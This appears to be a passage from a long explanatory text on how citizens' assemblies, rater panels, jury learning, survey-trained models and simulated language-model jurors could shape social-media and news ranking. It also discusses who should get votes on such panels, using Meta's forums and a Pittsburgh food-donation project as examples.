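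Governments can also seek this kind of advice. Between 2020 and 2022, the Canadian Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression considered how Canada should respond to harm from digital platforms and addressed their recommendations mainly to the federal government. Such advice can change a ranking formula only if a legislature turns it into law or a company decides to follow it.

### Meta's community forums

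Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done more of this than most companies. Its overview, updated in March 2026, lists five community forums.

| Forum | Participants | Countries | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2022 | 257 | 5 | Misleading climate content that fact-checkers can't debunk |
| Metaverse, December 2022 | 6,488 | 32 | Platform owners' responsibility for bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
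| Generative AI, October 2023 | 1,545 | 4 | Principles for how AI should engage with users |
| Generative AI, October 2024 | 887 | 5 | How AI agents should personalize experiences and interact with users |
| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 | 2 | How people should use AI agents and where they see value in them |

Published participant counts vary. *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports more than 6,300 participants in the metaverse forum. Democracy Technologies, a news site that observed the October 2023 forum, reported over 800 participants there.

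The climate forum, a pilot, had the topic closest to ranking. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, ran it as three online citizens' assemblies. Over three days, Facebook users heard from experts on Meta's policies, climate misinformation and freedom of expression, discussed the issue in small groups and voted on a fixed set of options. The assemblies favoured the same top options across countries and languages, and agreed that Meta should act to curb the spread of problematic climate content. The consultancy concluded that assemblies could shortlist options for a company to refine and test.

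From the metaverse forum onwards, Meta worked with Stanford and used a different method, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s. Participants answer a survey, read background material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. They don't have to agree on a text, which makes the method easier to run with thousands of people. The company gets percentages and can see how discussion changed them, but it has to do more of the interpretation itself.

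In 2023, software moderated the discussions by introducing the topics, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting quiet members to contribute. Democracy Technologies saw some good exchanges, including one about romantic relationships with chatbots. It also saw long silences, because many people didn't realize they could end their turn early. Some participants kept their cameras off and never spoke. Others were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen with the results.

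Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the topics together with Stanford, but the company had not promised beforehand to follow up on the results. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, accepted that it was fair to ask whether the company was committed to using them.

The clearest effect on a product came from the metaverse forum. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool, to people who build public worlds on Horizon, its virtual-reality platform. The tool is unrelated to ranking. Meta (2022) wrote that the results of the climate assemblies had "helped inform" its approach to climate content, which could mean anything from adopting a new policy to holding a single meeting.

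Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported that in early 2025 Meta eliminated the penalties that had pushed misinformation down its feeds. The assemblies had discussed posts that were misleading but contained no false claim that a fact-checker could debunk, so this change didn't necessarily reverse anything they had achieved. But it shows how easily a company can drop a ranking rule when nothing commits it to keep one.

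Meta's criteria for choosing topics also make it unlikely that a forum will discuss weights, because the company looks for topics that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". By that standard, Meta could reasonably ask a forum whether feeds should favour public-interest content, but not how much a comment should count on Instagram. Broad questions suit participants who have a weekend to discuss them, and the company's engineers decide the narrow ones.

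### When the organizer sets the problem

An organizer can also narrow the discussion by treating part of the question as already settled. Pop Stefanija and Heyman frankly describe doing this when they convened a citizens' jury in Brussels on a hypothetical AI system that would decide which households got less electricity during a partial power shortage. Because their project was about AI, they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether anyone should use AI for this purpose at all.

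At least one juror wrote in a questionnaire that the process was biased on many levels, above all because there was no debate about whether AI was necessary or desirable. A jury that could have discussed this might have preferred a fixed rota, or a list of protected buildings that any electrician could follow.

The choice of witnesses also limited the discussion. Jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but not from anyone who belonged to a local energy-sharing group. They also kept asking what data the system would use and how it would make decisions, but nobody could tell them because the system didn't exist. The organizers had selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third.

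The jury produced seven principles, including fairness, solidarity, safety and privacy. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that they had hoped to improve on the abstract lists that experts usually write, and that these principles resemble them. The principles also conflict in ways that the list doesn't resolve. Solidarity requires the system to redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people, while privacy requires it to collect as little data as possible. The system can't favour disadvantaged households without knowing which ones they are, and finding out might require data on income, illness or disability.

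The jurors had started on harder questions. In one exercise they had to choose which of two fictional households should keep its power, and they argued about vulnerability and equity with very little information about either home. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concluded that some dilemmas may be too complex for an AI system to resolve. A record of the jurors' choices and reasons might have been more useful to a designer than the word "solidarity".

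A panel on a social feed could run into the same problem. If a platform asks how much likes, comments and shares should count, it has already assumed that engagement should drive the ranking, when some members might want a chronological feed. The organizer has to limit the question somehow, because a panel that spends its only weekend discussing whether social media should exist won't help set the weights. But the organizer could publish members' objections to the question alongside their answers. Members of Ovadya's assembly could do more than object, since they write their own proposals, though the company would still choose the subject.

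### From a recommendation to ranking code

Even a clear recommendation on the right subject leaves a lot undecided. The climate assemblies agreed that Meta should take some action to curb the spread of problematic climate content. To implement this faithfully, an engineer would first have to know which posts it covered.

The Behavioural Insights Team defined problematic information as content that isn't necessarily false but may be misleading, low-quality or incomplete, and so likely to lead people to false conclusions. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* gives the example of a user with a large following who asks, on a winter day, why it is cold outside if climate change is real. The question could be a joke, sincere or a deliberate attempt to mislead. Someone has to write instructions for labeling such a post and decide whether the author's following matters. Raters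 then have to apply those instructions in every language the policy covers.

Engineers can then train a classifier on the labels to estimate the probability that a new post is problematic. They have to choose how high that probability must be before the recommender acts. Suppose that people publish a million posts about the climate and 20,000 of them are problematic. Two possible thresholds might work out like this:

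| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic posts caught | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Problematic posts missed | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Acceptable posts caught by mistake | 49,000 | 4,900 |

With the low threshold, the system catches most of the problematic posts, but three-quarters of the posts it acts on are acceptable. With the high threshold, it acts on a tenth as many acceptable posts but misses most of what the assemblies were worried about. Both thresholds count as "some action", but someone who cares mainly about free expression will prefer the high one, and someone who cares mainly about misinformation may prefer the low one. Engineers who pick a threshold therefore settle part of the dispute the assemblies met to discuss.

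They also need to decide what happens to a post above the threshold. One option on the ballot, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, was for Meta to educate and inform. The company could do that by attaching a link to reliable information, without changing the ranking. To change the ranking, it can multiply the post's score by a number below 1 or subtract a penalty.

Multiplying by 0.75 takes a quarter off every score, so a post with a score of 0.90 falls to 0.675 and one with a score of 3.00 falls to 2.25. Subtracting 0.30 takes a third off a score of 0.90 but only a tenth off a score of 3.00. Subtraction would therefore reduce the scores of the fastest-spreading posts by the smallest proportion, which seems to be the opposite of what the assemblies wanted.

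No one can tell from the size of the penalty how much less the post will spread. If the next-best post in one person's feed scores 0.60, a post that falls from 0.90 to 0.675 stays at the top. In another person's feed, five posts might score between 0.70 and 0.85, and the same penalty would push it down five places. The company would have to run an experiment to measure the penalty's overall effect.

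That requires a metric for spread. The company could count views of problematic posts, or calculate their share of all views of climate posts. Suppose people view climate posts 100 million times a month, and 10 million of those views are of problematic posts. If the recommender starts showing half as much climate content of every kind, views of problematic posts fall by half, to 5 million, but their share stays at 10%. Users also see half as much accurate reporting on the climate.

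Even with a good metric, someone has to decide how large a reduction is enough, and how much engagement or accurate content the company should give up to get it. The assemblies' recommendation includes no figure for either. Members met for only three days and saw no experimental results, so they couldn't reasonably be expected to provide figures, but the company could have gone back to them once it had results. Members could then have compared sample feeds with different penalties, much as staff at the Dutch public media organization compared prototype recommenders.

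The assembly members could also have judged some cases at the first meeting. If the organizers had shown them 200 real posts and asked which ones Meta should show to fewer people, engineers could have used the answers to test a definition and choose a threshold. For example, if most members had wanted to leave the winter joke alone, a classifier that flagged it would have been wrong by the assembly's standard.

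## Extending a small panel's judgments to every item

A panel can rate hundreds of items, but a platform ranks millions, so a panel's judgments can shape a whole feed only through a model that predicts how the panel would judge the rest. For example, if members of the climate assemblies had judged 200 posts, engineers could have trained such a model on those judgments.

### From a sample to a ranking score

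Suppose 100 panel members rate news stories for public value from 0 to 10. If each member reads 30 stories, the panel can give 300 stories ten ratings each. A random sample would consist largely of the most common types of story and perhaps include no court reporting, so it is safer to sort the stories by type and draw some from each.

Engineers then train a model on, say, 240 of the stories. The model receives information about each story, such as its text and source, and training adjusts it until its predictions come close to the panel's average ratings. The other 60 stories show how well it predicts ratings it has never seen. If it does well enough, it can score every story on the platform, and the prediction becomes one more term in the ranking formula:

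score = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ + uv

Here v is the predicted public value and u is its weight. The panel's ratings determine v, apart from the model's errors, but don't affect u, so someone still has to decide how much public value should count relative to likes and comments.

Those 60 stories aren't a sufficient test, because a ranking promotes the stories with the highest predictions, which are often ones the model has overrated. Suppose 1,000 stories all deserve a 5, and the model's errors range evenly from two points too low to two points too high. The top ten stories will all have predictions close to 7. So the platform needs new judgments after launch, both on stories that the new ranking promoted and on a random sample. Even an excellent model won't match every judgment, because people sometimes answer differently than they usually do, as they did in the kidney studies.

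### Jury learning

An average rating hides disagreement. A comment that every rater finds somewhat rude can have the same average as one that half find vile and half find harmless. *Jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts each rater's judgment separately and lets whoever runs the system choose which raters' predicted judgments count.

Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five ratings per comment. When the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as "toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

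Jury learning predicts how toxic a particular rater will find a comment, much as a film recommender predicts how much a particular user will like a film. The model combines information about the comment's text, the rater's groups (such as gender, race and politics) and the individual rater. The group information helps because most people rated only about 20 comments. The individual information captures how someone differs from others in the same groups.

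The operator then sets the characteristics for each seat on a jury, usually of 12 people. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and returns the median jury's verdict, along with the share of juries that reached each outcome.

Suppose a comment jokes about women drivers. The model predicts an average rating of 1.6 from women and 0.4 from men, and the platform treats a jury average of 1 or more as toxic.

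| Jury | Average predicted rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 women, 8 men | (4 × 1.6 + 8 × 0.4) / 12 = 0.8 | Not toxic |
| 8 women, 4 men | (8 × 1.6 + 4 × 0.4) / 12 = 1.2 | Toxic |

The predicted ratings are the same in both rows. The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which here is replacing two of the eight men in the first jury with women. An ordinary classifier in effect has a jury that nobody chose, made up of the people who happened to rate the comments it learns from. In this dataset, about 74% of those people were white.

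In tests on new comments, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction per comment. A version given only people's groups was off by 0.81, so group information reduced the error by 0.09 and information about the individual reduced it by another 0.20. For the average rating of a ten-person jury, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier.

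Errors also became more even across racial groups:

| Raters | Number in the test | Ordinary classifier's error | Jury learning's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Narrower groups are harder to handle. The test included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, for example, and the software does not create a seat if the dataset has too few people to fill it.

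Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for a hypothetical platform. On average, the share of non-white people in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. Using these juries instead of the ordinary classifier changed 13.6% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changes were mostly on contentious comments, where two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others.

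The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury, because the comparison also switched to a more accurate model. The new model might have changed some decisions even with the original mix of raters. To isolate that effect, the researchers would have had to run jury learning with both the original mix and the moderators' chosen mix.

### Predicting survey answers

Large platforms already use a simpler method in which they predict how everyone else would answer a survey from a few people's answers, and each user is the only judge of their own feed.

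*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-tap question at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video. The question appears only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video. The app shows it on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those produce a response, so a million views yield fewer than 100 answers but far more data on watch time and clicks.

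Simply mixing users' answers with behavioural data would leave the answers with almost no influence on the model, so Li and colleagues gave them a small set of parameters that behavioural data can't alter. This part of the system is trained to rank videos that users called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying. Another training term then pulls the main ranking towards the same order.

The researchers tested the system for seven days in two parts of the service. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. The changes were small, but Kuaishou considered them worthwhile and put the system into regular use.

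Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system for Facebook's short videos. Randomly chosen users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A small model uses the main system's existing predictions and other data to estimate the chance of a positive rating. This estimate goes into the final ranking formula, like the "worth my time" column in the example with posts A and B.

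Meta weights the answers to correct for who sees the survey and who responds. If light users make up half the audience but give only a fifth of the answers, each of their answers should count four times as much as a heavy user's. This works only if the light users who answer resemble those who don't.

The model classified 71.5% of answers correctly, up from 59.5% for the rule it replaced. Of the videos it predicted would be a good match, 63.2% were. Despite its errors, using the model in an experiment with more than 10 million users increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%.

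Survey answers and engagement improved together at both companies, so neither had to choose between them, and the results don't show how much engagement either would give up for more satisfied users. The survey questions also cover only the user's own experience. A listener can be satisfied with a feed that never recommends new musicians, and predicting that listener's satisfaction more accurately won't help those musicians.

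### Scoring news for public value

Survey respondents can also judge what would benefit other people. Someone bored by a report on water policy may still think the public should see it. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) proposes collecting such judgments from a nationally representative sample of Australians and using them to re-rank news. It defines *civic ground truth* as the audience's judgments about how important news is to society.

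Their plan starts with every article published in one month on News.com.au, a popular commercial news site. Software describes each headline by features such as its emotional tone, how surprising its combination of words is, and how many people look up the names in it on Wikipedia. It then groups similar articles, and the researchers draw a sample from every group. Survey respondents read a short description of the public interest and rate some of the articles for both personal and public interest. Finally, a model links the ratings to the headline features and to respondents' civic attitudes, so it can score articles nobody has rated.

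The last step looks like the weakest. "Council approves new water main" and "Council approves new bus shelter" would have similar tone, surprise and fame, so the model would probably give them similar scores even if the town had been without safe water for a year. Meese and Herbertson acknowledge that the Wikipedia measure favours celebrities and popular culture. They chose features that anyone can obtain from a public news page, though a model that read the full articles might do better.

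The researchers published the proposal in September 2025, before running the survey or the evaluation, so they had no results on accuracy or on readers' reactions. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO was already using part of the idea. Every day, it asks thousands of people through an app about the public value of programmes they have watched, and it uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. Unlike NPO's raters, the Australian respondents would judge articles that the researchers selected, including ones they would never have opened.

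Swedish Radio instead has its editors rate every story, so it has no ratings to predict. As Zachrison explained in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020), a story rates higher on public service value if, for example, it reports from a rarely covered area. The system converts the ratings into a single score. A strong story might start with 25 points and lose points from publication onward, so that an average new story overtakes it a couple of hours later. Local newsrooms began having the system arrange their pages and playlists by score in September 2020, and The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024) describes the ratings as still in use.

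Editors know more about the news than most survey respondents, and local editors know what matters to their audience. But some of their criteria reflect newsroom concerns. In Hamburg Media School's interview *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*, Zachrison lists "Are we first to report it?" among the questions used to judge a story's news value, but a listener might not care who was first. Editors also rated most stories as "standard", according to Zachrison, so freshness determines much of the order.

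The ratings changed the journalism as well as the ranking. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography of the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, concludes that the main effects inside the organization didn't come from sorting stories. Reporters spent less time at their desks because the categories rewarded reporting on location, and managers used the data to audit their work. If a public panel's ratings fed into a similar system, the panel could influence which stories get made without having been asked about that.

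Other public broadcasters in Europe use a language model to do the rating. Their Public Service Algorithm, which Yepnews describes, processes every article in a shared news hub and helps editors find stories with qualities such as in-depth analysis or rarely heard voices.

### Language models as stand-in jurors

Language models can also replace panel members, which is tempting because recruiting people is slow. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *CyberJurors* that assembling volunteers for a single online shopping dispute typically takes several days. They built a panel of simulated jurors that examine the evidence, consult earlier cases, discuss the dispute over several rounds and vote.

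The researchers collected 6,000 real disputes, each with the votes of 17 human jurors, and kept a third of them for testing. Their system predicted the verdicts about 6% more accurately than existing court simulators and about 9% more accurately than ordinary language models. But sellers won 62.6% of all the disputes, so a program that always sided with the seller would be right most of the time.

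Evidence can settle a shopping dispute, such as a video of a vacuum cleaner that won't charge. Judgments about social values depend more on who is judging, and the results for them are worse. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. They compared the models with a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics.

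On questions about social attitudes in the United States, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On questions about values in 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while models asked for a single answer were right between 17% and 25% of the time. The models were much better at estimating how a whole population's answers were distributed.

The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Newer models may do better, but the answers of the most capable models in this test were at least as stereotyped as those of the smallest.

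Such exaggeration would make the choice of jurors look more important than it is. Suppose women would give the joke about drivers an average rating of 1.3 and men would give it 1.1. Every possible jury would then call it toxic. If a language model predicted ratings of 1.9 and 0.5 instead, a simulated jury with four women would find the joke acceptable and one with eight would find it toxic. People could spend a long time arguing over jury seats because of a difference that was mostly the model's error.

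Other tests found almost the opposite problem: simulated people from different groups answered too much alike. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity changed the answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably in the right direction. Racial attributes were the least reliable. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that a model's arguments took only one side on half the survey questions, whatever the demographics. The studies didn't all use the same surveys or methods as Chen and colleagues, which may explain the difference. A platform couldn't tell in advance whether its simulated jurors would be caricatures or near-copies of one another, so it would have to test them against real people from each group.

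Giving a model an identity can still improve its labels. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) found that, across six minority groups, models identified hate speech more accurately when told to answer as a member of the targeted group than as an outsider. But a model can label accurately without reproducing any particular person's judgments. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) created personas for rating hate speech with an older model, Llama 2, and found that they didn't correspond directly to the human raters.

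The best evidence in favour of language models comes from asking them about groups instead of individuals. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, they compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of the relevant group. One model estimate was more accurate than one person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it. For women, it was about as accurate as averaging the direct answers of three to five women. Letting the models reason at length could make their estimates less accurate, because they shifted from estimating people's reactions towards applying a definition of toxicity.

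Matching three to five people is a low standard, however. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four women's yes-or-no answers will typically miss that figure by about 24 percentage points, and the average of 12 women's answers by about 14. A model that matches four women is useful when a platform can afford only one or two raters per comment, but it can't replace a well-recruited panel. Amin and colleagues say that people are still essential for rare or very specific groups, and wherever taking part matters in its own right.

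### Reasons, changing views and consent

A model of a panel usually learns from the panel's votes, not its reasons. Suppose jurors want fewer people to see a post about a mayor because its photograph is fake. If the model is trained only on the text and the verdict, it may learn to demote posts about the mayor. Engineers could ask jurors to record their reasons and check whether the model fails on cases where those reasons don't apply, such as a post about the mayor with a genuine photograph. Simulated jurors can also produce reasons, as they do in *CyberJurors*, but these explain the simulation's verdict and may be unrelated to why real jurors voted as they did.

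Jury learning also predicts votes without modeling discussion, so a simulated juror who is outvoted 11 to 1 can't persuade the others by pointing out something they missed. The lack of discussion probably matters little for a simple insult, but it could change the verdict on a post whose meaning depends on local history.

Judgments go out of date too. A panel that rated news in a quiet year might give low scores to reports of an unfamiliar virus abroad, and a model trained on those ratings would keep scoring such reports low after the virus had arrived. Kuaishou's system reduces this problem by learning continuously from new answers. A citizens' panel that meets for two weekends can't keep supplying answers, so the platform would need to reconvene it, recruit a new one or stop using the model after a fixed period.

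People may also object to being modelled. Someone who rated 20 comments for a research survey could become a juror in millions of later cases, on subjects they never discussed, with no way to withdraw. Filling particular jury seats may also require sensitive information, such as sexual orientation, which an attacker might be able to recover. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters about this risk when collecting new data.

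Removing personal details and keeping only a person's groups makes a model worse at predicting that person. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested 14 language models answering surveys on behalf of real people and found that comparisons between groups improved only when the models received each respondent's own record. Even then, the differences between groups depended more on the demographic label than on the individual. The study recommends that survey organizations test which estimates benefit from personal records before using those records. A platform could run the same test, ask panel members for permission to model them as well as to record their votes, and let them withdraw. If a member withdrew, the platform would need to retrain the model without their ratings, because deleting their name from the list of jurors wouldn't remove their influence on everyone else's predictions.

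## Who gets a seat and how many votes

Asking panel members for consent protects people already on a panel, but most people affected by a feed are never invited to join one. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that designers of a system meant to follow society's views must first decide whose views to include. Baum calls this *standing* and argues that designers can't leave that decision to the software. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to go gives no standing to the people who breathe its exhaust. Similarly, a feed trained only on clicks gives standing to people who click, and more to those who click more.

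A vote can't settle the matter either, because someone must first decide who may vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to enfranchise them. If a music service asks its users whether musicians should have a say in its recommendations, it has already excluded musicians from that decision.

### The boundary problem

A democracy needs a rule about who can vote before it can hold a vote. Political philosophers call this the *democratic boundary problem*. If another democratic body chooses the rule, someone must first decide who belongs to that body, and so on without end (Miller, 2020, *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*).

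The best-known answer is the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The political scientist Robert Dahl formulated its modern version in 1970 but had doubts almost immediately. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts such conclusions. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), he argued in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

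Goodin includes everyone "possibly" affected, meaning anyone whom any of the options might affect, because who is actually affected depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. For example, unknown artists gain if a music service votes to promote them, but nothing changes for them if it votes against the idea. If only those actually affected could vote, nobody could tell whether they were entitled to vote until the votes had been counted.

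*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. For example, a change in how a global feed ranks political posts could swing an election, and the winner's trade policy could put people on another continent out of work.

A narrower rival, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a vote to those who live under an authority's rules. Miller finds this more plausible, because rules that shape a person's life expose them to domination, and a vote offers some protection. Goodin replied in 2016 that this principle is also broad, since states pass laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to foreigners abroad. Miller answers that a law most people will never encounter doesn't shape their lives in the relevant way.

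Another option is to give an equal vote to everyone whose stake exceeds some threshold. Fung and Gray contrast this with giving people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. If a recommender affects 1,000 listeners and ten musicians, and each musician has 50 times as much at stake as a listener, the musicians get about 1% of the votes under the equal rule and a third under the proportional one. If each musician's stake is instead estimated at 150 times a listener's, the musicians get 60% under the proportional rule and can outvote all the listeners. Whoever estimates the stakes could therefore decide the result. Dahl wondered whether proportional influence would mean more votes for people who pay more tax, and a platform that measured stakes in money would have to give its advertisers a great many votes.

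Miller also questions whether a large stake is enough to earn a vote. Job candidates care a great deal about who gets the job, but they have a right only to fair consideration, not to a seat on the selection committee. This distinction makes the all-affected principle much more practical, because a platform could owe consideration to billions of people and seats to far fewer. But it works best when the people deciding are impartial. A selection committee usually gains nothing by choosing the wrong candidate, while a company may earn more from a feed that harms people, so those people can't rely as easily on its consideration alone.

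### Who has a claim on a feed

Users are subject to a feed's ranking rules whenever they open the app. They can leave it more easily than a country, though they might lose touch with friends. Their nationality seems irrelevant, because a company has no citizens and the same formula applies to users in Nairobi and California. But someone still has to decide how to divide the seats. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether votes on principles for AI should represent individuals or states. If a platform has 400 million users in one country and 400,000 in another, giving each country the same number of seats would give each user in the smaller one a thousand times the representation of a user in the larger one. Allocating seats in proportion to users would probably leave the smaller country with none.

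Creators have a strong claim to a seat because a change of formula can suddenly cut their income. They also have a conflict of interest, since every creator would like their own posts to rank first. It would be reasonable to let them help set general criteria but not judge cases involving their own work. Creators with large followings may want different criteria from beginners, so a single seat for creators could go to someone most creators wouldn't have chosen.

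Advertisers resemble firms bidding for a government contract, another of Miller's examples of people with a lot at stake but no right to take part in the decision. The company already has good reason to listen to advertisers. Content moderators have less bargaining power but possibly a better claim to a seat. If a formula rewards provocative posts, moderators have to review more of those posts, and they see what the formula promotes before almost anyone else does.

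Children are harder to include. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15, so leaving them out excludes many of those affected. Parents can speak for them, but a parent and a 14-year-old may disagree about what a feed should show. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* treats the competence needed to take part as a separate boundary problem, and mentions proxies for people who can't take part, such as future generations. Someone then has to choose the proxy and check that the proxy is expressing the absent person's interests rather than their own.

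Non-users harmed by what spreads on a platform are the hardest group to find in advance. For example, a man who has never had an account may lose his job because a feed showed millions of people a false accusation against him. Since this could happen to almost anyone, a lottery among the general public would include people who run the same risk. A panel could also hear from past victims as witnesses.

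Miller suggests looking at what a body decides and where its decisions apply, as well as who belongs to it. If a platform let a city decide how much local news its feeds should contain, a panel of that city's residents would be a sensible electorate. A citywide panel wouldn't work for a rule about false accusations, because a post recommended in one city can harm someone in another.

### How the food service filled its seats

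Lee and colleagues had to make most of these choices on a small scale in the Pittsburgh food project. They gave seats to the service's staff, charities, volunteer drivers and donors. All three employees who oversaw the matching of donations took part. The service invited everyone else by email through its contact list. The researchers replied to people in the order they responded, asked about their backgrounds to keep some variety, and limited each group to between five and eight people.

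Everyone who took part was white except one Asian participant. Of the 16 who answered a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree, and their median household income was $62,500, compared with about $41,000 in the neighbourhoods the charities served. Lee and colleagues say the racial mix reflects that of the city's volunteers and non-profit staff, and results from relying on people to come forward. They planned to recruit minority participants directly in the next stage. They also note that the service's drivers need a car and free time, so its contact list already left out many people.

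The people who ate the food had no seat, and charity staff represented them instead. Lee and colleagues explained that charities don't usually tell clients where the food comes from, so clients knew little about the service and had no experience of how its choices affected donors or drivers. They added that the service had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons, and that some clients had no regular access to email or a phone.

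The practical obstacles were real, but a researcher could have visited a food pantry. The argument from experience is weaker, because a client may know nothing about donors and still know that the bread arrives stale or that the pantry closes before people get off work. Charity staff may know this too, but they have their own interests. For example, they might prefer deliveries during office hours, while a client with a day job would want them in the evening.

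Representation through charities was also uneven. One representative came from a pantry with 500 clients a month, and another, with the same voting power, came from an after-school programme with 20. A child in the programme therefore had 25 times as much indirect weight as a pantry client. Another of the eight charity representatives came from an animal shelter.

### Why the staff had nearly half the votes

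Participants then discussed how many votes each group should have. All but one thought the shares of votes should depend on people's roles. The researchers averaged the participants' proposals and split each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Members | Group's share of votes | Each member's share | Group's share with one vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% | 13% |
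| Charities | 8 | 24% | 3.0% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% | 26% |

Each staff member's vote counted about eight times as much as a donor's. In a choice between two charities, the three staff members and any two volunteers would have had 52% of the votes, so five people could have outvoted the other 18.

Participants gave the staff the most weight because the staff ran the operation and knew the whole system best. That is a good reason to trust them on whether a pantry can store 200 litres of milk, but a weaker reason to give extra weight to their opinion on how much poverty should matter. Their knowledge also had gaps, since they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about short drives. The staff also had more power than their 46% share suggests, because a dispatcher still made the final choice.

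Donors got the fewest votes, even in the donors' own proposals, because they have nothing more to do with the food after they donate it. The people who eat the food had no votes, though by the same reasoning they should have had the most.

Participants thought the charities mattered because donations can't go ahead unless the charities accept them, and the drivers mattered because they had valuable experience with both ends of a delivery. An organization needs the cooperation of people who can refuse it, but if votes depend on the power to refuse, people who badly need the service get very few. On a music platform, for example, stars could threaten to leave and advertisers could stop paying, while an unknown musician would have no such leverage.

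These shares came from a vote, and someone had to choose who voted on them, which is the regress that philosophers worry about. Only two of the six donors completed all the sessions, compared with all three staff members. This probably made little difference, since 13 of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share and 14 of 15 ranked donors last or tied for last. Some of this agreement may have been politeness, because five participants discussed the weights in a workshop that included the staff. But nobody asked the clients, who might have proposed very different shares.

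### Open calls, appointments and lotteries

An open call like the one in Pittsburgh is cheap and attracts people who care. It also favours those with free time and strong opinions, and on a large platform it is vulnerable to organized campaigns. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and users quickly taught it to be obscene. Baum cites Tay as a case of giving standing to the wrong mix of people. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* adds that people might manipulate such a system by changing who makes up society. Doing this in a country would require a fertility policy or something much worse, but fake accounts are enough on a platform.

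Appointed representatives can bring expertise and speak for groups that are too small or vulnerable to take part in large numbers. A children's charity may describe the effects of a feed on 12-year-olds better than any panel of adults. But whoever makes the appointments can favour agreeable people, and an organization's staff don't always share the views of the people they speak for.

*Sortition*, or selection by lottery, makes it much harder for an organizer to pick friends or for a campaign to fill the panel with its supporters. Everyone on the list has an equal chance of being selected, whatever their stake, so small groups can easily be left out. If 1% of a platform's users earn money from their posts, a random panel of 100 users will include one such person on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will include none. Reserving five seats for these users would guarantee that they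 are represented, but then someone has to decide which groups deserve reserved seats.

A lottery also needs a list of people to draw from. A platform can use its accounts, although some people have several and non-users have none. Governments also have trouble with this. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes a German assembly on nutrition whose organizers wanted to send 20,000 invitations through at most 80 municipalities while giving every resident the same chance of receiving one. A standard method from survey research did not suit these requirements.

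### Correcting a skewed pool

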